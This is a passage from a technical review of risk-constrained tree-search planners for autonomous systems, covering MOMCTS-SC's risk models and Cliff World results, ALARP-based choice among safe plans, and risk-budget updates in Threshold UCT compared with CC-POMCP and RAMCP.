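To make them consistent, the designer derives the smaller models from the process model by grouping its states. This works only if all the states in a group behave alike. For any action $a$ and observation $z$, the probability of moving into a group $h$ and observing $z$,

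$$\sum_{s' \in h} T(s' \mid s, a)\, O(z \mid a, s'),$$

must be the same for every state $s$ in the group that the system is leaving. Eastwood and colleagues write the condition without the sum, which can't be right when $h$ contains several states.

This condition is easy to break. The risk model suggested for Cliff World has only three states, based on the robot's distance from the cliff: normal, near the edge and at the edge. Suppose the robot is one square from the cliff and moves right. If it is on the starting square, it walks off the cliff. If it is above the first cliff square, it falls with probability *p*, and if it is above the second, it can't fall. The same move at the same distance can have a risk of 1, *p* or 0, so a model that contains only the distance can't be exact.

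Such a model could still be safe if it always used the highest figure, but the robot would then never reach the goal. The last step to the goal is a move down from a square two squares from the cliff. The same move from two squares above the cliff ends in a fall if the robot also slips, so the model would give both moves a risk of *p*, which in the test was 100 times the limit. Eastwood and colleagues report that the robot did reach the goal with the distance model, so their version must have used more information than the distance, or a figure below the worst case.

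The conditions can also conflict. Suppose the true probability of a slip is $10^{-6}$ but the process model uses $10^{-7}$. A risk model with the true figure is inconsistent with the process model, and one that is consistent understates the risk. The designer can meet both conditions only if the process model is already right about slips, but the purpose of a separate risk model was to avoid needing a process model that is accurate about safety. It would be more sensible to require that the models agree on which situations are hazardous and let the risk model have its own probabilities.

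### One pass of the search

Each pass begins at the root of the tree, where the planner draws a possible state from its belief. The planner then follows existing branches until it reaches a node where it should add a new action. This depends on a rule called progressive widening, which allows a node more branches as its visits increase. In a common version, a node with 100 visits can have up to ten branches.

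To choose among existing branches, UCT needs a single number for each, but here each branch has a vector of costs. Eastwood and colleagues use a solution from Wang and Sebag (2012), in *Multi-objective Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, who replace UCT's score with one based on *hypervolume*, a measure of how good a whole set of plans is. For a set $P$ of cost vectors and a reference point $z$ that is worse than all of them, it is

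$$HV(P; z) = \text{volume of } \{x : c \le x \le z \text{ for some } c \in P\}$$

The delivery robot's plans A, B and C take 5, 8 and 10 minutes and have risks of 10, 6 and 1. On a graph of time against risk, with the reference point at (12, 12), each plan covers the rectangle between itself and that point. Together the three rectangles cover an area of 40, which is the hypervolume. Without B the area would be 32, so B adds 8 to the hypervolume even though it is not the best plan under any weighted sum of time and risk.

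To score a branch, the planner starts with its average costs and subtracts an exploration bonus from each, which gives an optimistic cost vector $\ell$. The score is

$$W = \begin{cases} HV(P \cup \{\ell\}; z) & \text{if nothing in } P \text{ dominates } \ell \\ HV(P; z) - d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance from $\ell$ to the line that joins up the plans in $P$, measured in the direction away from $z$. A branch with optimistic costs of (7, 7) would raise the area to 43, so it scores 43. One with (9, 8) is worse than B on both counts and about 2.1 from the line between A and B, so it scores about 37.9. The planner follows the branch with the higher score. In a test on scheduling linked tasks across a network of computers, Wang and Sebag found that their method did as well as the best existing ones but took more computing time.

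When a node needs a new action, MOMCTS-SC picks the one it has tried least. Before simulating it, the planner updates the mode model, which may switch risk models on or off, and then updates the active risk models. If they estimate that the action's risk is above the limit, the planner deletes the action from that node and considers the next one. The mode model has to be updated first, or the planner might check the action against the wrong hazards.

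Once an action passes, the planner simulates the rest of the run in the process model. It adds a node for the action and another for the observation that followed, and stores the updated mode and risk models with the observation. It then goes back up the tree and updates the visit counts and cost vectors. The risk entry of each vector comes from the risk models, so a dangerous action counts as dangerous even if no simulated run ended in an accident.

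The pseudocode checks only the action about to be added to the tree, not the moves that complete the simulated run. The costs passed back up the tree may therefore include those of moves that the planner would later forbid.

The planner also compares the total costs of each simulated run with its current Pareto front and adds them if nothing on the front dominates them. Because these costs come from a single run, luck can distort the front. In Cliff World, a robot on the short route reaches the goal in four moves if it slips only as it leaves the second square above the cliff. If the planner recorded risk by whether the robot fell, this run would have costs of (4, 0) and dominate every other route. The risk model replaces the zero with the risk of the run's moves, whether or not the robot fell, but it doesn't correct the move count, which is still four because of a lucky slip.

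When a change of mode activates a risk model, the planner also needs a starting belief for it. Eastwood and colleagues propose three ways to get one:

- The designer fixes the starting state in advance for each change of mode. They did this in Cliff World.
- The planner works it out from the observations it made before the risk model became active.
- The risk model starts in a special "uncertainty" state, and an extra objective pushes the search towards actions that update the sensor readings. This needs less knowledge of the particular problem, but adding an objective makes the search harder.

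### Risk as a limit and as an objective

A planner that only limits risk treats every permitted plan as equally safe. With a limit of $10^{-8}$, it doesn't distinguish the safety of a plan with a risk of $9 \times 10^{-9}$ from that of a plan with a risk of $10^{-9}$ that takes a second longer. MOMCTS-SC also keeps risk as an objective, so both plans stay in the Pareto front, and a later step can weigh the extra safety against the extra second.

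An objective alone wouldn't be enough either, especially for small risks. In Cliff World with a slip probability of $10^{-6}$, the short route takes 5 moves with a $10^{-6}$ chance of a fall, or $(5, 10^{-6})$, and the safe route takes 7 moves with no chance of one, or $(7, 0)$. If the reference point is 12 moves and a certain fall, or $(12, 1)$, the short route covers an area of almost 7. Finding the safe route adds only 0.000005, while saving one more move would add about 1, so a search guided by these areas would give the safe route almost no priority. If the designer instead measures risk in falls per million runs and puts the reference point at $(12, 2)$, the short route covers 7 and the safe one adds 5. The limit removes the dangerous action whatever units and reference point the designer chooses.

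In their example, Eastwood and colleagues apply the limit to the probability that a single action leads to a hazardous state. A hundred actions with risks just under $10^{-8}$ would all pass, although the whole run could have a risk of nearly $10^{-6}$. This makes no difference in Cliff World, because one move on the short route is far over the limit.

### The Cliff World results

With a slip probability of 0.5, the planner avoided the cliff even without a risk model. One policy it found follows the seven-move route and adjusts to each slip. It has four equally likely runs, which take five, six, six and seven moves. The average is six moves, one fewer than without slips, because slipping carries the robot towards the goal.

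With a slip probability of $10^{-6}$ and a limit of $10^{-8}$, the search chose the short route without a risk model and the seven-move route with one. Eastwood and colleagues got the seven-move route both when the risk model was a full copy of the grid and when it was the three-state model.

How much safer the longer route is depends on how we read the slip rule. If the robot can slip only on leaving a square marked V, as in their diagram, the short route has a risk of $10^{-6}$ and the longer one has none. But their description could also mean that it can slip on leaving any square. The short route then has two dangerous moves, because a slip on the first move to the right lands on the first cliff square and a slip on the next lands on the second:

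$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

On the seven-move route, the robot now falls only if it slips twice in a row. The first slip, on the first move to the right, drops it to the square above the first cliff square, and the second, on the next move, takes it over the edge. The probability of both is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-12}$. This assumes that the robot repeats a failed move upwards but, after slipping towards the cliff, keeps moving right. If it climbed back up first, the risk would again be zero.

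On either reading, the short route is at least 100 times over the limit, and the longer one is at least 10,000 times under it.

### What the test leaves open

The paper's only test is Cliff World. It has sixteen squares, and in one version the risk model is a copy of the process model, so the planner could have calculated the best policy exactly without search. The result confirms that a calculated probability is better than one estimated from too few samples, but it doesn't show that a designer could build a small, accurate risk model for a chemical plant.

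Eastwood and colleagues motivate their method by saying that permitting only actions proved safe in advance can hamper performance significantly. They don't compare their method with that approach, and Cliff World couldn't have shown a difference, because a fixed rule against moving right from the first square above the cliff would have produced the same seven-move route. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue more generally that fixed worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost, and that a system should assess its own risk as it operates.

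A fair comparison would need an action whose risk changes with what the robot observes. Suppose the slope is wet in 1% of runs, and the robot slips with probability 0.001 on a wet slope and never on a dry one. A fixed rule has to allow for a wet slope, so it always sends the robot on the seven-move route. Now add a sensor that misses one wet slope in 10,000 and gives no false alarms. When it reports a dry slope, the probability that the slope is wet is about one in a million, so the risk of the short route is about $10^{-9}$, which is within the limit. A planner with a risk model could therefore take the short route in 99% of runs and average about 5.02 moves.

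The saving disappears if the sensor misses one wet slope in 100, because the risk is then about $10^{-7}$. A planner whose risk model contains the wrong miss rate would take the short route anyway. The mistake could also go unnoticed for a long time, since at that risk a fall happens only about once in ten million runs. A risk model lets the planner use small probabilities, but someone has to know them, and there is seldom much data on rare events.

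Eastwood and colleagues leave open how to build risk models that are valid for a real domain. They also say that it is hard for a tree search to guarantee when it has found a safe policy, so a system that must act in real time may need a fixed fallback.

### Later risk models

Gleirscher's framework also separates the process from the risk, and it builds the risk model out of *risk factors*. Each factor divides the states of the process into safe, risky and unlabelled ones, and lists the events that lead into or out of danger. Gleirscher proves rules for combining these factors, so a designer can build a model of many hazards and check that it is consistent. The framework is qualitative, though, so it can show that an action leads towards a collision but not whether the probability is above $10^{-8}$. Gleirscher also starts with unlabelled states and marks the dangerous ones as he finds them,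 because treating everything as unsafe at first can be too restrictive. If a planner treats the unlabelled states as safe in the meantime, its risk estimates will be too low whenever the designer has missed a hazard, which is the error that Eastwood and colleagues most want to avoid.

Rob Alexander, one of the original authors, later worked on something closer to the mode model. *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021) is about a car that follows another at a safe distance. A neural network reads speed-limit signs and estimates how likely each reading is to be right. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, combines the neural network's output with the car's speed and distance to estimate which of six safety states the car is in. Each state has a fixed response,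 such as continuing, slowing down or braking to a stop.

When the sign reading was 70% likely to be right, the network gave the safe state a probability of 70%, and the car continued. At 40%, it gave a probability of 60% to the state in which the car can't verify that it is safe, and the car switched to a more basic form of cruise control. Gautam and colleagues count this as a success, because a car that always trusted the sign would have continued. But the car acts on whichever state is most probable, so it continues even with a 30% chance that it has misread the limit. A misread sign is much less serious than a crash, but the same rule would be unacceptable for a severe hazard. The test also had only eight cases and used artificial data for every input except the sign.

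*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the whole of MOMCTS-SC, with a separate risk model whose output serves as both a limit and a cost. Its planner finds a path for a ship by growing a tree of possible waypoints across a chart and reconnecting branches whenever it finds a lower-cost route. At points along each leg, a Bayesian network estimates the probability and severity of a collision or grounding. The planner converts these estimates into a risk index between 0 and 1. An outcome that is certain to occur scores 1 if it is a catastrophe, such as loss of life, and 0.25 if it is a hull breach.

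A leg is forbidden if its risk index exceeds 0.15 at even one of these points. Otherwise, risk adds to the route's cost. With the settings Gezer and colleagues used, and ignoring turns, each metre adds 0.1 plus 90 times the index. A metre at the limit adds 13.6, as much as 136 metres without risk, so the ship will take a long detour to avoid risk that the limit allows.

Gezer and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of the entrance to Kristiansund harbour in Norway, a far more realistic problem than Cliff World. But the risk figures are much less meaningful, because they come from expert judgement and weren't calibrated against accident data. Taken literally, the limit would allow a 15% chance of catastrophe at a single point. They say that the probabilities are for comparing places, not accident frequencies, so the limit can't show that the ship meets a target such as $10^{-8}$.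 A related planner, in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), also uses collision and grounding probabilities from a Bayesian network, and supplies evidence for only five of the network's variables, including water depth and distance to shore.

The ship planner also casts doubt on whether a separate risk model saves computation. The risk model takes up almost all of the planner's running time, and doubling the number of waypoints roughly quadruples the number of risk calculations. Gezer and colleagues note that in the worst case even approximate calculation in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large network. They therefore use the time available for replanning to set a limit on how long one risk calculation may take. They also require that the planner can calculate the network's inputs at any position and that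 every hazard has its own variables for occurrence and severity. A planner can use a network that meets these requirements, but the network's probabilities could still be wrong.

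## Choosing among plans that are all safe enough

A risk limit rarely leaves only one plan. MOMCTS-SC returns a set of plans that all meet the limit, some safer and some cheaper, and either a person or the system must pick one. Always picking the cheapest could mean accepting much more risk to save a little money, while always picking the safest could mean spending a lot to remove almost no risk. To choose, Eastwood and colleagues use a rule from British safety law that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

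### The legal principle

The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, tells inspectors in its guidance that the key case on what the principle means is *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The 1949 case was about securing the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if it costs slightly more than its benefit is worth.

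HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets this test within a framework of three regions:

- In the *unacceptable* region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- In the *tolerable* region, people put up with a risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. They expect those responsible to assess the risk properly, keep it ALARP and review it periodically.
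- In the *broadly acceptable* region, the risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE would not usually ask for more precautions, but the duty to take any that are reasonably practicable still applies.

HSE puts the top of the tolerable region for an individual's annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the bottom at 1 in 1,000,000 for both. It describes these figures as guidelines.

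A planner's risk limit corresponds to the upper boundary, but it applies to a single run, while HSE's figures apply to a year. Suppose each run of a machine has a one in a million chance of killing the same member of the public. That person's annual risk is about 1 in 100,000 at ten runs a year, which is tolerable, but about 1 in 1,000 at 1,000 runs a year, which is ten times the limit. A designer who starts from an annual limit therefore has to divide it by the number of runs per year before giving it to the planner.

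### Putting a figure on gross disproportion

HSE converts a precaution's cost and benefit into money to compare them. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values the prevention of a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, or twice that for a death from cancer. HSE explains that a value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so the figure is not the price of a person.

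The checklist then multiplies the benefit by a *disproportion factor*, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. In its example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

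There is no formula for the factor. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The factor rises with the risk because a judge in the Edwards case said cost should carry less weight when the risk is greater.

Eastwood and colleagues skip these stages and use a single figure, suggesting as an example that spending more than £5 million per life saved may be disproportionate. That is about 3.7 times HSE's 2003 value.

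### The selection algorithm

The algorithm takes the set of plans that the search has returned and works through it as follows:

1. Sort the plans from the lowest risk to the highest. On a Pareto front, this also sorts them from the most expensive to the cheapest.
2. Take the safest plan and the next one on the list, and calculate the difference in risk and the difference in cost.
3. Give both differences to a function *g*, which answers true or false.
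4. If the answer is true, stop and return the safer plan of the pair. If it is false, move one place down the list and compare the next pair.
5. If no comparison gives true, return the last plan, which is the riskiest and cheapest.

The algorithm's choice depends on *g*, which Eastwood and colleagues describe as the factor by which "the cost of risk reduction is far greater than the benefit gained". This suggests that *g* is true when the safer plan's extra cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But the algorithm returns the safer plan when *g* is true, so on that reading it would choose extra safety only when the cost far outweighed the benefit. If the extra cost was not grossly disproportionate at any step, the algorithm would continue to the end of the list and return the riskiest plan.

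The algorithm fits ALARP only if *g* is true when the step to the riskier plan is *not* justified. Let $c_i$ and $r_i$ be the cost and risk of plan $i$, and $V$ the most that the operator must spend per life saved. Then *g* should be true when

$$\frac{c_{i-1} - c_i}{r_i - r_{i-1}} \le V$$

The left side is the money saved by moving to the riskier plan, divided by the expected deaths it adds. If this ratio is at most $V$, the operator has to pay for the safer plan.

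Suppose a planner for a driverless quarry truck has a limit of $10^{-5}$ expected deaths per trip and returns three plans.

| Plan | Expected deaths per trip | Cost per trip | Expected deaths in a million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁸ | £70 | 0.01 |
| B | 10⁻⁶ | £50 | 1 |
| C | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | £45 | 8 |

The algorithm first compares A with B. Over a million trips, A costs £20 million more than B and prevents 0.99 more deaths, or about £20.2 million per life. That is above £5 million, so *g* is false and the algorithm next compares B with C. Over a million trips, B costs £5 million more than C and prevents seven more deaths, or about £0.7 million per life. The operator has to pay that, so *g* is true and the algorithm returns B.

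With *g* defined the other way round, the algorithm would have stopped at the first comparison and returned A, at £20 million per life.

### Stopping too early

The algorithm compares only neighbouring plans, so adding a plan can change the result even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the search also finds a plan with a risk of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ that costs £69. It belongs on the Pareto front because it is cheaper than A and safer than B. Moving to it from A saves £1 and adds $4.9 \times 10^{-7}$ expected deaths, which is about £2 million per life. The algorithm therefore returns A without reaching B, although B is £20 cheaper than A and the extra safety of A costs £20 million per life.

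This could happen often with tree search. When two plans are nearly identical, random variation in the simulated runs can determine whether the estimated saving per life is above or below £5 million, and a long list of similar plans gives the algorithm many chances to stop.

The algorithm starts with the safest plan, so if it stops early, the plan it chooses will cost more than necessary but will never be too risky. An algorithm that started with the lowest-cost plan and moved towards safety would find B here, but in other cases it could stop at a plan that was too dangerous.

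A better fix is to compare all the plans at once. The planner adds £5 million per expected death to each plan's cost and chooses the plan with the lowest total. The totals are £70.05 for A, £71.50 for the extra plan, £55 for B and £85 for C, so the planner chooses B whether or not the extra plan is on the list.

### Which plan to compare with

HSE's guidance can lead to a different choice from the algorithm's. HSE says the operator should compare each option with the present situation and choose the one with the lowest remaining risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. If the truck currently follows C, switching to A costs £25 more per trip and prevents 7.99 deaths in a million trips. That is about £3.1 million per life, so A passes the £5 million test and the operator would have to adopt it.

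The average of £3.1 million per death prevented combines two steps with very different costs. Going from C to B prevents seven deaths for £5 million, and going on to A prevents one more for another £20 million. If the operator had switched to B last year, B would be the present situation and A would fail the test. It seems odd that an operator with a worse record must buy the more expensive plan, and comparing neighbouring plans avoids this. But an operator who used the algorithm couldn't assume that an inspector would agree with it.

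HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a reason to fall short of established good practice. If other quarries normally run their trucks as plan A does, the operator can't use the figure of £20 million per life to justify plan B. A planner can allow for this by removing any plan that falls short of good practice before comparing costs.

### The price of a life

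Many people object to putting a price on lives at all. HSE acknowledges that people find some hazards morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits, and that comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk. The tolerability framework supplies that limit by ruling out the unacceptable region first, as a planner does with its risk limit. This only partly answers the moral objection, because the planner still trades money against deaths within the limit. Refusing to name a price wouldn't avoid the trade, since an operator who chose B over A by instinct would still be declining to spend £20 million to save a life.

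Even people who accept a price disagree about how high it should be. In the quarry this makes little difference, because the algorithm picks B at any price between about £0.7 million and £20.2 million. HSE's 2003 value falls in this range, as do 2, 3 and 10 times that value. When the plans are closer together, the price can determine which one the algorithm picks.

The law behind the factor may also change. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the court in *Quantum v Baker* called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute, and a review of nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. The review's summary, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), also says that the government, not individual regulators, must define the tolerable level of risk. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*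 quotes a Treasury statement that the government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. HSE said in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it still relies on the tolerability framework and says the principles have not changed.

A single price also leaves out the level of risk and the number of people who die together, both of which HSE wants the test to reflect. Because *g* takes only the differences between two plans as input, it treats a step from one to two deaths per million trips the same as a step from eight to nine. HSE would allow a higher factor for the second step. To apply one, *g* would also need the plans' total risk as an input. HSE says that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each, but both add ten to the expected deaths. A designer could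 give large accidents extra weight, but would then have to defend that weight as well as the price.

### When the risk estimates change

The choice of B depends on risk estimates that may change during the trip. Suppose it starts to rain, and the risk of B rises from $10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$ while A and C stay the same. B is still within the limit of $10^{-5}$, so a planner that checks only the limit will keep B. But over a million trips, A now prevents 5.99 deaths for an extra £20 million, or about £3.3 million per life, so the algorithm would choose A. It switches to A once the risk of B passes about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, well below the limit.

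Running the algorithm again takes almost no time, since it only compares a short list of plans. But the truck may already be halfway through plan B. Money already spent shouldn't affect the choice, and there may be no way to join plan A from the truck's current position. The planner therefore needs a new list of plans that start from that position and count only the remaining costs and risks.

New evidence can also lower a risk. If the rain stops, the planner can go back to a cheaper plan. HSE likewise lets an operator relax precautions when circumstances change, provided the risk is still ALARP.

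The estimates may also have been wrong from the start. According to the HSE checklist, some inputs to these calculations are uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a cost that exceeds the threshold by less than this factor is not a convincing reason to reject a precaution. If the true risk of B were three times the estimate, A would cost about £6.7 million per life and the algorithm would still choose B. At five times the estimate, A would cost about £4 million per life and the operator should have chosen A. An error that large is quite possible for hazards as rare as these.

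### Fixing the weights beforehand

Adding £5 million per expected death to the cost of each plan gives a weighted sum of cost and expected deaths. If the designer had known that figure before the search, the planner could have used it as a weight from the start and returned B directly. It would not have had to find A and C, and more of the search time would have gone to plans that might be chosen.

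Choosing afterwards still has advantages. The planner can apply the risk limit before it weighs the objectives. For example, once the limit has removed the delivery robot's five-minute plan, any weight below 0.4 selects the eight-minute plan, which no weight could select before. The operator can also see how much the choice depends on the price of a life and, without searching again, can change that price or make it rise with the risk.

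An operator who sees the plans before setting a price per life can pick whatever price justifies the plan they wanted. At £25 million per life the algorithm returns A, and at £0.5 million it returns C. The designer can prevent this by fixing *g* before the search and letting the planner apply it afterwards. This settles the preference in advance, as a weight does, but the planner can still apply it to the whole list of plans.

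## Keeping account of the risk already taken

A risk limit covers a whole run, so a planner that replans partway through must track how much of the limit is left. This remainder, called the risk budget, is harder to track than fuel because a robot can use up some of it without anything happening to the robot.

### Paying for a gamble that succeeds

Suppose a run may have an expected cost of at most 5, and the robot takes a gamble with a 50% chance of costing 10. The gamble has an expected cost of 5, so it uses the whole limit. If the gamble turns out to cost nothing, a planner that subtracts only the costs that have occurred will wrongly allow a further expected cost of 5. If the robot uses that allowance, the expected cost of the run is 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

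The winner could also repeat the same gamble until it loses. Every run would then eventually cost 10, twice the limit, even though the planner found a budget of 5 before each gamble.

The planner should instead subtract the expected cost of 5 as soon as the robot gambles, which leaves a budget of 0 whether it wins or loses. As Kurečka and colleagues put it, a 50/50 gamble that costs *C* if lost adds at least *C*/2 to the policy's expected cost, however it turns out. In general, let $\Delta$ be the budget before an action, $c$ the immediate cost and $\Delta'$ the budget afterwards. An update is sound if

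$$\Delta \ge \mathbb{E}\left[c + \gamma_c \Delta'\right]$$

where the average is over everything that could happen. If losing cost only 6, the gamble would have an expected cost of 3, and the remaining budgets could average 2. The winner and the loser could have 2 each, or the winner could have 4 and the loser nothing. The condition permits both, so the planner also has to work out where the budget is worth most.

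The discount factor $\gamma_c$ makes the budget grow over time. With $\gamma_c = 0.95$, a robot can double its budget by waiting 14 steps without incurring any cost. The same distortion lets a planner reduce its discounted risk by postponing a crash.

### Threshold UCT

Kurečka and colleagues' planner, Threshold UCT, estimates how much reward is achievable within each possible budget. Every node of its search tree stores a Pareto curve of expected cost against expected reward. Because policies may randomise, the curve consists of straight segments, and the planner only needs to store the corners.

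A robot collecting gold enters a corridor that leads with equal probability to a room with eight pieces of gold or a room with two. Taking the gold in either room sets off a trap that costs 10, but the robot can leave the gold at no cost. The curve for the rich room runs from (0, 0) to (10, 8), and the curve for the poor room from (0, 0) to (10, 2).

The planner combines the curves of the possible next states into a curve for each action, and the curves of the actions into a curve for the node:

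$$\mathcal{P}(h,a) = \mathrm{prune}\left(\sum_{t} \delta(t \mid h,a)\Big[(c,r) + (\gamma_c,\gamma_r)\cdot\mathcal{P}(h,a,t)\Big]\right), \qquad \mathcal{P}(h) = \mathrm{prune}\left(\bigcup_{a}\mathcal{P}(h,a)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\delta(t \mid h,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $t$, and $(c,r)$ is the immediate cost and reward. The discount factors multiply the cost and the reward of each point separately. The sum includes every way of picking one point from each next state's curve and averaging them. Pruning then removes any point beaten by another point or by a mix of other points. These are Bellman equations, the standard method of working back from the end of a run, applied to whole curves instead of single numbers.

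The corridor has four combinations of corners. The robot can take no gold (0, 0), gold only in the rich room (5, 4), gold only in the poor room (5, 1), or gold in both rooms (10, 5). Pruning removes (5, 1).

A new node starts with the cost and reward of one simulated run, plus the point (0, 0). The extra point stops the planner from abandoning a part of the tree just because the first run through it had a high cost.

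#### Choosing an action

With a budget of $\Delta$, the planner finds the corner with the highest cost within the budget, $c_l$, and the corner with the lowest cost above it, $c_h$. It takes the action that leads to the second corner with probability

$$\sigma_h = \frac{\Delta - c_l}{c_h - c_l}$$

and otherwise takes the action that leads to the first. The expected cost is then exactly $\Delta$. In the poor room with a budget of 4, for example, the robot takes the gold with probability 0.4. If the budget covers every corner, the planner picks the action with the highest reward. If it covers none, the planner picks the action with the lowest cost.

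During the search, the planner also gives each action an exploration bonus:

$$\mathrm{expl}(h,a) = C\,\alpha(h)\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)+1}}$$

$N(h)$ and $N(h,a)$ count the visits to the node and to the action, and $\alpha(h)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values achievable at the node. The planner adds the bonus to the reward of every corner and subtracts it from the cost, so a rarely tried action looks both better and safer than estimated. Since $\alpha(h)$ adjusts the bonus to the range of outcomes, the choice of $C$ matters less than in ordinary UCT. Kurečka and colleagues tried values of $C$ from 0.1 to 20 and found little difference.

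#### Updating the budget

After the robot acts, the planner first accounts for any random choice between actions. If it mixed two actions, the budget becomes the cost of the corner it drew, $c_l$ or $c_h$. For example, if a robot in the poor room had a budget of 4 and drew "leave the gold", its budget is now 0, because it already used the 4 on a 40% chance of incurring a cost of 10. If the planner didn't mix actions, the budget stays the same at this stage. $\Delta_{act}$ denotes the resulting budget.

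The planner then divides $\Delta_{act}$ among the states that the action could have led to. It finds the highest reward $\rho$ that the action can earn with this budget, and the point $(c_s, r_s)$ on each next state's curve that produces it:

$$(\Delta_{act}, \rho) = \sum_{s}\delta(s \mid h,a)\Big[(\gamma_c c_s,\, \gamma_r r_s) + \big(c(h,a,s),\, r(h,a,s)\big)\Big]$$

If the robot has reached state $t$, its new budget is the cost of the point for that state:

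$$\Delta' = c_t$$

With a budget of 5 in the corridor, the best point is (5, 4), where the budget rises to 10 if the robot finds the rich room and falls to 0 if it finds the poor one. If the budget stayed at 5 whichever room the robot found, the robot would take the gold half the time and collect 2.5 pieces on average, instead of 4, at the same expected risk.

Sometimes the budget is off the end of the curve. If it is more than $c_{\max}$, the highest cost on the action's curve, the planner keeps the surplus in case its estimates are too optimistic:

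$$\Delta' = c_t + \frac{u}{\gamma_c}\cdot\frac{B - c_t}{B - m}$$

Here $u$ is the surplus, $\Delta_{act} - c_{\max}$, and $m$ is the average of $c_s$ over the states that the action could lead to. $B$ is the highest single-step cost multiplied by the number of steps. Kurečka and colleagues say that this shares out the surplus in proportion to predicted cost, but the formula gives more to states with a *lower* predicted cost. If the budget is less than $c_{\min}$, the lowest cost on the curve, the planner charges the whole shortfall to the state that occurred:

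$$\Delta' = c_t - \frac{c_{\min} - \Delta_{act}}{\delta(t \mid h,a)\,\gamma_c}$$

Kurečka and colleagues prove that these updates meet the soundness condition according to the planner's own estimates. They also prove that, for any positive margin, enough simulated runs per decision will keep the expected cost from exceeding the limit by more than that margin. The theorem doesn't give the number of runs needed, and it doesn't cover the reward.

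### Two earlier update rules

Kurečka and colleagues argue that two earlier tree-search planners, CC-POMCP and RAMCP, update their budgets unsoundly and can therefore exceed the limit even after finding a safe policy.

CC-POMCP comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. It maximises reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times cost, and adjusts the weight as it searches, raising it when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. This is a weighted sum, except that the planner finds the weight itself and can mix actions that tie. When it takes an action without mixing, its budget becomes

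$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - \bar{c}(h,a)}{\gamma_c}$$

where $\bar{c}(h,a)$ is the action's expected immediate cost. This rule handles the opening gamble correctly, because it subtracts the expected cost of 5. However, it leaves the same budget whatever state the robot reaches. In the counterexample from Kurečka and colleagues, the limit is 0.5 and an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. One always costs 1. In the other, the robot could avoid any cost, but it has a budget of 0.5 and spends it. The expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A sound rule would leave a budget of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

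The formula matches Lee and colleagues' pseudocode, but their text describes a different rule, which sets the new budget to the policy's expected cost from the belief actually reached. With exact estimates, that rule would give the right budgets of 1 and 0. The counterexample therefore shows a fault in the algorithm as written, and the fault would be fairly easy to fix.

RAMCP, from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), ignores cost while it simulates runs, then solves a linear program over the finished tree to find the action probabilities that earn the most reward within the limit. Kurečka and colleagues found that RAMCP's budget sometimes grows by more than the soundness condition allows, until the planner in effect ignores the limit. Petr Novotný worked on both RAMCP and Threshold UCT.

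### How the three planners compare

Kurečka and colleagues tested the planners on three tasks:

- In *Avoid*, a robot collects gold in a maze with traps. A trap may destroy the robot, which costs 1 and ends the run, so the expected cost is the probability of being destroyed. The small mazes have 36 squares and the large ones 625.
- *SoftAvoid* uses the same mazes, but a trap always charges a small fixed cost and the run continues.
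- In *Manhattan*, a vehicle drives between 250 junctions in New York, with random travel times based on real traffic data. It can accept or decline requests for maintenance at eight places. Completing a job earns 1, and arriving late costs 0.1.

They ran each planner 300 times on each of about 4,000 configurations, which differed in their maps, limits and other settings. The table gives the share of configurations in which the average cost was within the limit, at the longest planning time allowed.

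| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| Avoid, large | 76% | 77% | 40% |
| SoftAvoid, small | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| SoftAvoid, large | 81% | 91% | 52% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% | 25% |

CC-POMCP looks safest in Manhattan because it declined almost every request. In some settings, Threshold UCT earned about ten times as much as CC-POMCP. RAMCP earned about as much as Threshold UCT when it stayed within the limit, but it often exceeded the limit.

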